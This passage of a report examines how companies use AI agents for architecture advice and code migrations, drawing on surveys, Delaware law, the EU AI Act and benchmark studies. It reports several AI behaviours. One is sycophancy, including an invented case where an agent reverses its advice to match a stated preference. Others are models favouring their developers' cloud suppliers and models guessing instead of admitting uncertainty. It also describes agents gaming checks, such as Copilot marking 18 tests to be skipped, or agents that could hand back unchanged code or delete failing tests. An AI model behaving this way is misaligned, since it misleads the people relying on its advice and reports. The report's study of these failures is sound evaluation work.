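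Fear of falling behind rivals is also common, and sometimes rational. In the survey of chief executives, 56% thought competitors had a stronger AI strategy. Most companies have several competitors, so more than half could be right that at least one is ahead. But 65% of the same chief executives worried more about spending too much on AI while the market had no clear leader than about spending too little. Dataiku describes a fear of committing early to the wrong supplier and being stuck with the contract. A chief executive with that fear would probably be slower to approve the ticket company's new database.

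Boards add pressure on behalf of investors. Dataiku's release gives two figures, 62% and 67%, for the share of chief executives worldwide who faced board pressure for measurable results from AI. In the United States, the share rose from 61% to 72% in a year. Eighty per cent of chief executives worldwide thought their jobs would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed to deliver. ABA Journal's *Company execs who don’t deliver on AI may face job risks* reports another Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, in which 74% of chief information officers saw their jobs as at risk over AI results.

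That fear could make executives check proposals either more or less carefully. A migration that fails publicly may end a career, which is a reason to test the database first. But a board that expects savings this quarter will notice a delay long before it notices a poor choice of database, so an executive who expects to be judged on quarterly results has a reason to approve. The surveys don't show which effect is stronger.

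Pressure to decide quickly also encourages approval. In a Confluent survey reported by DIGIT, 59% of leaders said AI had raised expectations of fast and decisive answers, 82% said they had to choose between a fast decision and an informed one, and 83% felt less stressed when AI backed them up. For a leader in a hurry, an agent's agreement may bring relief even when it adds no new information.

There is less evidence on job cuts, the subject of Quinn's complaint about Amazon. Deloitte expects managers to find it harder to judge AI's outputs and know when to override them as companies remove layers of management and give each manager more people. Neither Quinn nor Deloitte compares how well a company reviewed proposals before and after a round of cuts.

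Cutting engineers while agents produce more proposals could nevertheless leave worryingly little time for each review. If ten senior engineers each spend four hours a week on reviews and share 20 proposals a week, each proposal gets two hours. If the company keeps six of those engineers and its agents double the number of proposals, each proposal gets 36 minutes. The agents might save reviewers some time by preparing test results, but the company would also have fewer people who could tell whether the tests were the right ones.

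Some companies have become more cautious despite these pressures. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results of VentureBeat surveys from July and August. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Only 140 people answered in August, and they were different volunteers from those in July, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

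Experience may explain some of the caution. Among organisations that tested AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. Plumb says the survey doesn't establish why attitudes changed.

### Who answers for a bad decision?

In many companies, nobody is sure who owns decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34% of senior executives surveyed by the consultancy Pearl Meyer thought this was consistently clear. If the new database fails, the chief executive can point to the head of engineering, who can point to the engineers' paper, and the engineers can point to the agent.

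Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers reliance on outside advisers if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the advisers' professional or expert competence.

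This wording fits an agent poorly, because the section refers to an outside adviser as a "person", and software is neither a person in the ordinary sense nor a member of a profession. A director who argued that the agent's output had become a company record would be stretching a provision written for the company's own books and files. It is safer for the board to rely on a report from the head of engineering, even if the agent wrote most of it. Directors therefore have a legal reason to want a human name on the proposal. The name is useful if that person has checked the proposal, but otherwise it does harm by hiding the agent's role.

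Directors still need to ask questions when a proposal carries a human's name. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a 20-minute oral presentation. Section 141(e) didn't protect them, because they had received no proper report and had made too little effort to find out how the price was set. A board that approved a costly migration on the basis of one slide could face a similar argument. In practice, few database choices reach a board, and Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness. Section 141(e) protects only directors, so it would not help the head of engineering.

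The European Union's AI Act deals with over-trust more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may not be enough, though, since a warning didn't stop the students in Skitka's study from following wrong instructions.

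Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or as safety components in critical infrastructure. An agent that helped keep a major data centre running safely might qualify, but one that recommends a database to a ticket seller ordinarily would not. The ticket seller would then have no duty under Article 14 to guard against automation bias when it chooses a database. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

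## How good is the architecture advice?

Researchers have measured how relevant agents' architecture advice seems, how many risks it lists and how closely it matches what experts wrote. They have rarely followed a proposal after a company adopted it, so their results don't show how often the advice is right. The studies show more about how agents arrive at a proposal and what agents are likely to miss.

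### What an agent reads and what it misses

When the ticket company asks for a proposal, the agent starts with the request and any standing instructions, then searches the code. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code searches for keywords, opens files as it needs them and automatically loads an instruction file kept with the code. OpenAI's Codex works similarly. None of the eleven used retrieval-augmented generation for code, a method that fetches relevant passages from a prepared collection and gives them to the model.

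An agent that searches by keyword can miss code that uses different terms. Suppose it looks for everything connected with refunds, but the engineer who wrote that part of the program called them "reversals". The agent may try other words, as a person would, or it may conclude that nothing depends on the old database's refund feature. The head of engineering can't tell from the finished proposal which happened.

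Much of what determines whether an architecture suits a company isn't in the code. Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, note that a realistic recommendation requires an understanding of the company's budget and its team's abilities, which their agents lacked. The ticket company's agent might also not know that the old supplier charges a penalty for leaving early, or that engineers never change anything in the week a stadium tour goes on sale.

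The company can supply some of this, for example by uploading a contract. But perhaps only one engineer could repair the new database at three in the morning, and nobody has written that down. Documents can also mislead an agent, as the outdated wiki did at Amazon.

People may need experience to notice such gaps. For *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 65 software practitioners about the limitations of using language models for design. Eight, all with more than five years' experience, mentioned the models' dependence on context. None of the 36 less experienced respondents did. The numbers are small, and because people answered in their own words, some may have known about the problem without mentioning it.

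### Familiar tools and suppliers

When nobody specifies how to do something, an agent uses defaults it learned in training. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave four coding agents, two running Anthropic models and two running OpenAI models, six small programming choices, such as how to name a field. With no existing code to imitate, the agents chose the same default in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360.

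These were choices of style, and an agent might choose a database differently. But if the pattern extends to larger decisions, an agent could reproduce a poor design because the company already uses it. Two agents from different developers could also recommend the same thing because they share a default, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the default suits the company.

Models also favour certain options in larger choices. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) cites Gu and colleagues, who argue that models tend to use popular libraries (packages of ready-made code) and overlook less popular ones that do the same job. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that models favour particular cloud suppliers and sometimes replace services in existing code without being asked.

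Popularity is a sensible criterion up to a point, because a popular database has more documentation and the company can more easily hire people who know it. The preference is harder to defend when it changes for reasons unrelated to the customer. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites research by Ong and Vikati, who found that the libraries Claude Code recommended shifted with releases that introduced a new model rather than those that changed only the surrounding tool. A company could therefore ask the same question about the same code a month apart and get a different recommendation.

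Catal and colleagues tested whether models favour services from their own developer or its close partners. They had 13 models write code for 20 tasks that needed an outside service, such as storage or messaging, which several suppliers offered. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to one of these suppliers. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as a comparison:

bias = share of a model's choices that go to its affiliated supplier − share of the unaffiliated models' choices that go to the same supplier

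A messaging task shows why the subtraction is necessary. Every model used Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's. If that pattern held in every run, Google's models would have a bias of zero on this task, because the unaffiliated models also chose Google, and Amazon's models would have a bias of 100 percentage points.

Across all the tasks, six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant bias towards their affiliated supplier when they wrote single pieces of code. The largest bias was 18.8 points, and it rose to 39.2 points when models worked as agents and built a ten-file program. If the first file used the affiliated supplier, later files for unrelated jobs such as translation often used it too, up to 90.3% of the time for one model.

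Staying with one supplier can be reasonable, since the company has only one bill and one set of access controls to manage. But the company could become dependent on that supplier through a dozen small choices that nobody made deliberately. The tests measured what models used when writing code, so they don't show what the models would recommend if a manager asked them to compare suppliers. The tests also didn't include Anthropic's models.

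### When the supplier is the adviser

The conflict of interest is more obvious when a cloud supplier provides the adviser. AWS's Well-Architected Agent, released in preview in October 2026, analyses a customer's AWS environment. AWS says it makes recommendations on cost, security, performance and resilience, with fixes that fit the customer's business goals. Ghoshal contrasts it with a 2018 AWS tool that relied on customers to answer a structured set of questions about their systems. The agent inspects the systems directly and identifies how its suggestions might affect costs.

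According to Convective's *AWS Well-Architected Agent*, the agent covers more than 65 AWS services and ranks its recommendations by impact and effort. It doesn't apply them, and AWS warns that they may contain errors or incomplete information.

AWS earns money when companies use AWS. Its agent may still tell the ticket company that a server is twice as large as it needs to be, even though AWS would lose revenue if the company switched to a smaller one. But an agent that reads only AWS accounts can't easily tell whether another supplier would be cheaper.

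AWS can answer that its agent looks for savings and that customers control when and how to carry out each action, as it stresses in Europa Press' *AWS lanza Well-Architected Agent, una IA agéntica para optimizar entornos 'cloud'* (2026). The article also reports AWS's argument that assessing cost and resilience together can show when a saving would endanger an important application. Jerry Rapisarda, an AWS director of engineering, similarly says that another AWS agent, which manages cloud spending, is meant to help customers either spend less or run more for the same money, according to Techstrong.it's *AWS previews FinOps agent to optimize consumption of cloud resources*.

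This is a fair answer to the charge that AWS's agent would run up the bill. A supplier that helps customers cut waste is more likely to keep them. But it has no such reason to help them leave, and being able to reject each recommendation doesn't show customers the options that were left out. The ticket company could sensibly ask AWS's agent how to run its systems better on AWS, and ask someone else whether those systems should be on AWS.

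Convective also describes practical limits. A server running a 15-year-old application looks like any other from the outside, because the application's scheduled tasks and data connections are recorded in its own settings, so a recommendation to move or rebuild the server could be right for AWS but wrong for the application. The agent also can't see systems that the customer hasn't yet moved to AWS. And if the customer asks it to cut costs and improve resilience, someone still has to decide which matters more.

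Convective sells AWS reviews and migration work, so it benefits if customers think the agent isn't enough. Companies don't need to trust Convective's example of the old application, though, because their own engineers can check where their application keeps its settings. Neither Convective nor Europa Press reports how often the agent's recommendations turn out well.

### Asking with an answer in mind

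How people phrase a request also affects the advice they get. In this invented example, a team of eight engineers at the ticket company asks an agent whether to split the company's one large program into twelve services. They provide the code, last year's traffic and the size of the team, but don't say which option anyone prefers.

The agent recommends keeping one program and moving only the online waiting room into a separate service, because the waiting room takes most of the load when a big tour goes on sale. It points out that twelve services would leave each engineer responsible for one and a half. A purchase that now happens inside one program would also depend on several network connections.

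The next day, the engineers start a new session with the same files and the same question, but add one sentence: "Our head of engineering is convinced that we should split it." The agent recommends twelve services. It explains, reasonably, that the company could expand each one separately and that a fault in one need not stop the others. Near the end, it now describes the extra work for a team of eight as a "manageable challenge".

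The software has not changed. This is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy. It would not be sycophancy if the engineers had asked for the best case for splitting the program, because the agent would then be doing what they asked. Sycophancy is hard to detect in a single answer because every argument in it may be true. The engineers would notice it only by comparing answers, for example by telling the agent in a third session that the head of engineering wants to keep one program.

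It can also make a recommendation nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose the head of engineering thinks splitting the program is as likely to be right as wrong. When people ask neutrally, the agent recommends splitting in 80% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. A recommendation to split then raises the chance that splitting is right from 50% to 73%:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.30) = 0.73

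Now suppose that stating the preference raises those rates to 95% and 85%. The same recommendation leaves the chance at 53%:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) = 0.53

The head of engineering may have good reasons for wanting to split the program, but the agent's agreement adds almost nothing to them because it isn't an independent second opinion.

Researchers have measured sycophancy in simpler tasks than architecture advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants praised a text more when users said they liked it and less when users said they disliked it. When users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%.

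*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models showed sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases. Giving way to the user led to a correct answer in 44% of all cases and a wrong one in 15%. In mathematics, researchers can tell helpful changes from harmful ones because they know the answers, but the ticket company has no known correct architecture to check the advice against.

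All these models are now old, and current ones may be more or less sycophantic. The BCG consultants described earlier saw almost the opposite behaviour: GPT-4 defended its recommendation when they objected. An agent could do both, adopting the head of engineering's preference at the start and then defending it against the engineers who doubt it.

### Good arguments for a decision

Models are better at producing relevant arguments than the risk of sycophancy might suggest. For *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 architecture problems from the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub, each with a decision and the reasons people had given for it. They then prompted five models, in three different ways, to write their own reasons.

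Depending on the method, the models reproduced 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments on average. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's, mainly because the models made many more arguments than the experts did. Zhou and colleagues judged another 64% to 69% of the models' arguments helpful, 4% to 5% of uncertain correctness and 1.6% to 3.2% potentially misleading.

The models had training data from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are not a guide to current agents. The low share of misleading arguments is encouraging, but a proposal can fail because of one bad argument even if the rest are good. If 2.4% of arguments are misleading and errors occur independently, a proposal with 30 arguments has about a 52% chance of containing at least one misleading argument.

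The task also did not test whether the models would have chosen well, because they wrote reasons for decisions that people had already made. A model can give sound reasons for splitting a program when there are better reasons for keeping it whole. The experts' decisions had not been proven successful either. For the Stack Overflow problems, Zhou and colleagues required an answer that the person asking had accepted or that other users had voted for, which doesn't show how well the system was running a year later.

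Wang and colleagues studied how people use such advice by analysing 291 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025. The conversations contained 376 design tasks, of which 52 were about architecture, meaning a system's overall structure. The architecture tasks took a median of 11 rounds, and none ended after one, while questions about standard design patterns took a median of two. Developers therefore seem to have treated architecture as something to discuss, although long conversations might also mean that the early answers were poor.

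Across all 376 tasks, developers opened by asking ChatGPT to recommend a solution in 24% of cases and to check an existing one in 14%. More often they wanted an explanation or code. Developers chose which conversations to share, so embarrassing ones are probably missing.

In the survey, 22 of the 65 practitioners mentioned early detection of design flaws as a benefit, and nine mentioned help with choosing technology. The most common complaint, from 32 people, was that the answers were too long. This matters for the ticket company because a reader who stops at page five won't see the condition on page six.

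### Testing a design against scenarios

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) tests whether a design can do its job, which a list of arguments doesn't show. Before anyone builds the system, architects, managers and others who depend on it start with the business goals and break them down into qualities such as speed and security. They write scenarios for each quality, rank them by importance and difficulty, and work out how the design would handle the highest-ranked ones.

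A speed scenario for the ticket company might require the website to complete 99% of payments within five seconds while 200,000 people try to buy tickets. A security scenario might require customers' card details to stay safe after someone steals an employee's password. For each scenario, the evaluators record risks and decisions they consider safe. They also record sensitivity points, which are decisions that strongly affect one quality, and trade-off points, which are decisions that affect more than one. Moving payments into a separate service is a trade-off point if it protects them from faults elsewhere but makes each purchase slower.

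Evaluating a design with ATAM takes three to four person-weeks, which Kakran and colleagues estimate costs between $5,000 and $10,000, so many organisations skip it. The researchers built four agents to do the work, playing a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team. The agents evaluated 18 designs with ATAM and 21 with SAAM, an older method that focuses on how easily engineers can change a system. A run took between two and seven minutes on average, depending on the model and the method, and the most expensive cost about 40 cents.

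Two of the three researchers then compared the agents' reports with published human evaluations of the same designs and scored the reports out of five.

| Method and model | Relevance | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAM, Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| ATAM, DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| ATAM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| SAAM, Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
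| SAAM, DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| SAAM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Kakran and colleagues summarise the results as 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, but no model achieved both. Gemini scored the 4.5 using ATAM, and Claude scored the 3.9 using SAAM. Completeness matters most to a company trying to avoid a bad migration, because it reflects how many of the important risks identified by people the agents also found. An average of 3.5 out of five doesn't show which risks the agents missed.

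The agents often listed many risks that were technically valid but unimportant to the business, and sometimes prioritised minor details over structural problems. They also raised some useful points that the people had missed, such as how long realistic missile simulations would take in a military wargame system.

These results probably overstate how well the agents would do at a real company. The agents worked from tidy summaries of published case studies, while a company's real documents are incomplete and contradict each other. An AI model also played the customer, so nobody could tell the agents about a requirement that wasn't in the summary. The human evaluations were already public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Kakran and colleagues recommend using the agents to prepare a draft that an architect then cuts down and corrects. Since a draft costs 40 cents,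 this could be worthwhile even if the architect deletes half of it.

### Documents that score well

A company's use of agents to write architecture documents shows how much the quality of a document can differ from that of the design. In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) describe introducing an agent at a large industrial software organisation. The agent drafts documents from the company's existing diagrams and templates, and a person must approve each one. The researchers scored 45 documents, including 13 that the agent had rewritten from human-written originals.

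The agent's versions scored a median of 19 percentage points higher than the originals. Documents people wrote before the new tools averaged 58% of the maximum score, and the agent's averaged 89%. Klatt and colleagues caution that new templates and better source material account for some of that difference. Klatt worked at the company and built the system while evaluating it.

The agent's documents scored 100% for completeness and 93% for consistency, but the scoring didn't cover whether the design was sound. Although the template requires at least one alternative to every decision and a reason for rejecting it, an agent can meet that requirement for a bad decision by naming a weak alternative.

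The scores also varied much less, with their standard deviation falling from 19.2 points to 3.8. Readers benefit from this consistency, but they may lose a useful warning. A hasty human author often leaves gaps that make a reviewer suspicious, while an agent can describe a poorly considered design as neatly as a good one. In interviews, 11 of 13 practitioners rejected using agent output that no person had reviewed. One warned that polished documents might lead reviewers to skip the review.

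Agents can also produce the design itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Requirements and Architecture*, built a team of four agents that turns a written list of requirements into an architecture and evaluates it. On ten cases, they compared it with MetaGPT, an agent system designed mainly for writing code. The new system's designs were more complete, less complex and clearer about how the parts should communicate. Industry architects who examined its designs for ten real specifications found them coherent and suitable for development.

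Beating MetaGPT doesn't show that the agents design as well as an experienced architect. A design can also score well on measures of structure and still be wrong for the team. Twelve well-separated services with clear connections might score better than one large program, even if a team of eight could run only the large program reliably.

### What tests of newer models add

Several of these studies used models far behind the best available in late 2026. Li and colleagues found that design quality depended heavily on the underlying model, so current agents should do better. Two recent tests of general abilities give some idea of what may still go wrong, although neither is about software architecture.

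The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that all six models fell short of the standard the group expects of its employees on every task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

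The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with those habits might settle on the first workable architecture and defend it when an engineer proposes a better one. But the test measures models against one employer's standard for its own research. A company without a good architect might still get better advice from an agent than from anyone on its staff.

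The other test measures whether a model admits when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, counts how often a model guesses on the factual questions it can't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them at its maximum effort setting, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

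These percentages are shares of the questions a model can't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer 12 times. If the second guesses on 4% of them, it gives about one wrong answer and declines 29 times.

An agent can look up many of the facts that a model would have to remember in this test, but it can't look up the penalty for leaving the old database supplier if nobody has given it the contract. A model prone to guessing might then calculate its 30% saving as if there were no penalty, while a more cautious one would ask. The test doesn't measure this directly, but it suggests that the choice of model could matter as much as the choice of question.

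### What happened after adoption

Little research on AI in software work covers architecture. Wang and colleagues cite a review of research published between 2017 and January 2024, in which 0.92% of the studies classified by activity were about software design. They also cite a review by Schmid and colleagues, which found that many studies of language models in architecture had no baseline for comparison.

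Even when someone has clearly acted on the advice, the evidence tends not to show how well it worked. One of Wang and colleagues' survey respondents worked at a company with very old technology and said that GPT had helped in choosing a replacement. The researchers followed the respondent in counting this as a benefit, but their survey didn't cover whether the replacement was a good choice.

It is difficult to track how an architecture decision turns out. By the time a poor choice of database becomes apparent, the company's traffic, prices and staff may have changed. If the new database is slow, the cause could be the agent's recommendation or the way engineers carried it out. The company also can't observe what would have happened if it had kept the old database. Proposals managers reject are even harder to assess, because usually nobody carries them out.

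The rule for deciding when to check requires p, the chance that the advice is right, and a relevance score of 4.5 out of five can't be converted into that probability. The ticket company could start its own record by writing down each proposal's predictions, such as a 30% saving within a year, and comparing them with the later bills. That would test the agent's forecasts, which are easier to judge than its choice of architecture. But by the time the company had enough comparable cases, it would probably be using a different model.

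## Can agents complete a migration in controlled tests?

Researchers can judge a migration more easily than the advice to migrate, because the old system shows what the new one should do. Their results also bear on the argument that wrong technical choices are easy to reverse, since the ticket company would need a second migration to return to its old system.

### Why the old tests are not enough

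Programmers often confirm a bug fix with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. A migration starts from software that already works, so tests of how it behaves can't show that the migration happened. Suppose the ticket company has 5,000 tests of its website and asks an agent to rewrite the site in another language. If the agent hands back the original code, all 5,000 tests pass. The original code would pass another 5,000 such tests as well.

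Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this problem "blindness" in *SWE Refactor Bench*. An agent can also exploit it less openly, by copying an old file under a new name or by writing a thin layer in the new language that forwards every request to the old program. A migration therefore has to remove the old technology and keep the software behaving as it did before.

An agent can make the code changes a migration requires and still leave the application failing tests. *Using Copilot Agent Mode to Automate Library Migration* (Almeida, Xavier and Valente, 2025) describes an experiment in which GitHub's Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, was asked to upgrade ten applications to a new version of SQLAlchemy, a Python library for working with databases. In the median application, Copilot correctly made 100% of the required code changes, but the median share of tests that passed fell from 100% before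 the upgrade to 39.75% after it. Only two applications passed all their tests. In another, Copilot had set 18 tests to be skipped, and they failed when the researchers ran them.

The 100% figure also overstates the agent's performance. Across all ten applications combined, the agent changed only 45% of the places that needed changing, because one application contained 124 of them and the agent changed fewer than a tenth of those.

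*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 228 Java projects that worked with Java 8 but not Java 17. Unchanged code couldn't pass, but an agent could cheat by deleting a failing test or the code it covered. To guard against this, the study required the original tests to pass and limited how far the share of code covered by tests could fall. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded on 52.3% of the projects. An average Java project would probably be easier, because the study excluded projects that already worked with Java 17. However, the coverage limit catches only large deletions, so some of the successes may not have been genuine.

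Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

### Three stages and a score

Hong and colleagues designed their experiment to meet both conditions. They chose 20 real open-source projects and a migration for each, such as rewriting the compression library zlib from C to Java. An agent received the original code, the tools for both technologies, written instructions and between 6 and 30 hours. It had no access to the internet or the tests. The researchers tested eight models, four of them at several effort settings, which gave 26 combinations. Each combination attempted every task once, for a total of 520 runs.

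The assessment has three stages:

1. **Audit.** A language model reads the old and new code and answers questions such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times and the majority decides. One failed question ends the run with a score of zero.
2. **Fixed checks.** The researchers ran the original software and recorded how it responded, which gave them 130,118 checks, or about 6,500 per task. The migrated software has to pass every check for its task.
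3. **Hunt for differences.** Six other agents each get an hour with both versions to find something the original does that the new one doesn't. An opinion isn't enough. A hunting agent has to supply a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the migrated version.

The score for a run is

score = A × B × (0.4 + 0.6 × s ÷ 6)

A is 1 if the run passes the audit and 0 if it fails. B is 1 if the run passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise, and s is the number of hunting agents, out of six, that find nothing. A migration that passes the audit and every check scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8 if four hunting agents find nothing. A migration that fails even one of the 6,500 checks scores zero.

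Hong and colleagues report average scores out of 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 47.0 at its second-highest effort setting. The score includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of migrations completed. Five of the model's 20 runs passed all three stages, and the rest of its score came from six runs in which at least one hunting agent found a difference.

### From 520 runs to 28

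| Where the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one fixed check | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Passed both, but a hunting agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

Of the 520 runs, 340 passed the audit. Of those, 88 also passed every fixed check, and 28 of the 88 survived the hunt, or 5.4% of all runs. A company that relied on the fixed checks alone would have accepted 118 migrations, including 30 that failed the audit.

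Some of those 30 failures are debatable. In one, Opus 5 rewrote cmark, a program that converts formatted text, from C to Rust. The new version passed all 4,184 checks, but it failed the audit because it followed the C code statement by statement and managed memory by hand in the same way. Developers often move to Rust to avoid the errors that managing memory by hand can cause, so the rewrite missed much of its purpose. But it was still a rewrite, and a company might accept it as a first step. Five of the 30 failures were of this kind.

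The audit seems reliable overall. Two software researchers who hadn't seen its verdicts judged 156 of the runs and agreed with it on 140. The audit was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, and 12 of those 14 runs would have failed the fixed checks anyway.

### Ninety-nine per cent

Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% (about 197) passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. Of the roughly 197 runs that reached 99%, 28, or about one in seven, passed all three stages. A manager who hears that a migration passes 99% of its tests could easily take it to be finished when it probably isn't.

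A run that passes at least 99% of 6,500 checks can still fail up to 65. Across the experiment, 140 runs passed between 99% and 100% of their checks. These runs failed a median of 12.5 checks, and 18 of them failed only one.

Some of those single failures would have annoyed many people. Four models moved the same website to a new framework, and each failed only one of 21,769 checks. The new site handled its addresses differently, which broke every bookmark and shared link. In a milder case, five models moved a cryptography library to a new build tool and failed only the check on its description, so its public download page would have been blank.

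The average share of checks passed is a poor measure of how often an agent completes a migration. The Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 93.9%, slightly more than the 92.8% of Opus 5 at its best setting, but only two of Kimi K3's 20 runs passed all three stages.

The hunting agents found differences that nobody had thought to check. For example, ChartMuseum, a program that stores software packages, handles an upload in one of two ways depending on a line in the request. When that line contained an extra space, the original and one migrated version handled the upload differently. The hunting agents that succeeded took a median of 17 minutes.

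### Build tools and languages

The results differed by type of migration. A build tool turns source code into software people can install, so replacing it leaves most of the program unchanged. A framework is the ready-made structure on which developers build an application. A platform port adapts a program to a different kind of machine or host system.

| Type of migration | Tasks | Passed the audit | Of those, passed every check | Of those, survived the hunt | Share of all runs that passed everything | Average score |
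|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool | 3 | 80.8% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 7.7% | 31.4 |
| Platform | 3 | 57.7% | 37.8% | 23.5% | 5.1% | 17.2 |
| Framework | 7 | 72.5% | 18.9% | 56.0% | 7.7% | 12.0 |
| Language | 7 | 54.9% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 2.2% | 5.6 |

Build-tool migrations scored 31.4 and language rewrites 5.6, which makes sense because a language rewrite replaces the program itself. But the build-tool score overstates how well agents did. The share of runs that passed everything was the same for build tools as for frameworks. Build-tool migrations scored higher than framework migrations because many reached the hunt and earned partial credit there.

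Most of the successes in each category also came from one or two tasks. All six successful build-tool runs came from the cryptography library. Nine of the 14 successful framework runs came from a file-upload server with only 803 lines of code. Three of the four successful language rewrites were from JavaScript to TypeScript, which is largely JavaScript with added type information. Only one of 156 runs succeeded at any of the other six language rewrites.

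### Is the test too harsh?

The agents in these tests worked without people, but a company's agents needn't. Bun's makers, for instance, have completed a move between languages. A company can have engineers answer its agents' questions and notice when one is stuck. The SQLAlchemy study shows how much that might help. In the application with 124 places to change, the agent got stuck in a loop because of an incompatible library. Updating the library would have solved the problem, but the researchers had decided to answer every request for help with "keep going". Internet access might also have helped Hong and colleagues' agents, which couldn't look up documentation.

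A company can also give agents the results of its tests. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that migrates a program in stages. One agent writes the code, a second runs tests that neither may change, and the first fixes any failures. A third compares the old and new programs and adds anything missing to the plan. The system passed 1,166 of 1,180 tests in migrations from Java to Python and all 63 in migrations from C to Rust. A rival team of agents using the same model passed 1,029 and 47, respectively.

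This is good evidence that agents can repair faults they learn about, but weaker evidence that they leave no others, because nobody used six agents to look for them. Habibi and colleagues warn of a "silently unfinished port", which compiles and passes its tests but doesn't do everything the old program did.

All-or-nothing scoring is harder to defend as a standard for every company. A ticket seller could launch with a blank download page and fix it later, but not with refunds going to the wrong accounts, and a pass rate of 99.9% is compatible with either fault. Treating every failure as fatal makes sense for a library such as zlib, which other people's programs use in ways its maintainers can't foresee. The ticket seller would do better to read the list of failed checks and decide which ones matter.

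Whether a migration passes the hunt also depends on which agents do the hunting. Two of the six hunting agents used Opus 5, and each found a difference in more than half the migrations it examined, about twice the rate of the others. Without those two, 46 runs would have passed instead of 28. Hong and colleagues didn't give human engineers the same tasks, so the 5.4% shows how rarely agents delivered an exact replacement by themselves, but not whether people would have done better. A careful human team might also fail one check in 6,500 or have a difference found by one of the six agents.

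Opus 5's runs at its best setting cost about $75 each on average. A nearly correct migration at that price could save engineers months, provided they can find what is wrong with it. Paying for several attempts may help less than it seems, because on 13 of the 20 tasks none of the 26 attempts passed all three stages.

### Newer models and other tests

Stronger models have appeared since August. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on rewriting each of 30 command-line programs in four other languages, and ten COBOL programs in Java. The models work offline and can't see the tests, and a submission that only wraps the old program scores zero. As of late October, Opus 5 passed an average of 57.5% of the tests, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 69.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 67.7%.

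That is quick progress, but these scores are again average shares of tests passed. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests on 89 of the 120 command-line rewrites, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 73. Vals AI says Fable 5 was the only model to pass every test on any rewrite, and it did so on six. That claim may not cover Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which now rank above Astra, because Astra is still listed as the leader in Vals AI's commentary. Vals AI has since revised the tests, and a few faulty ones could have kept good rewrites below 100%.

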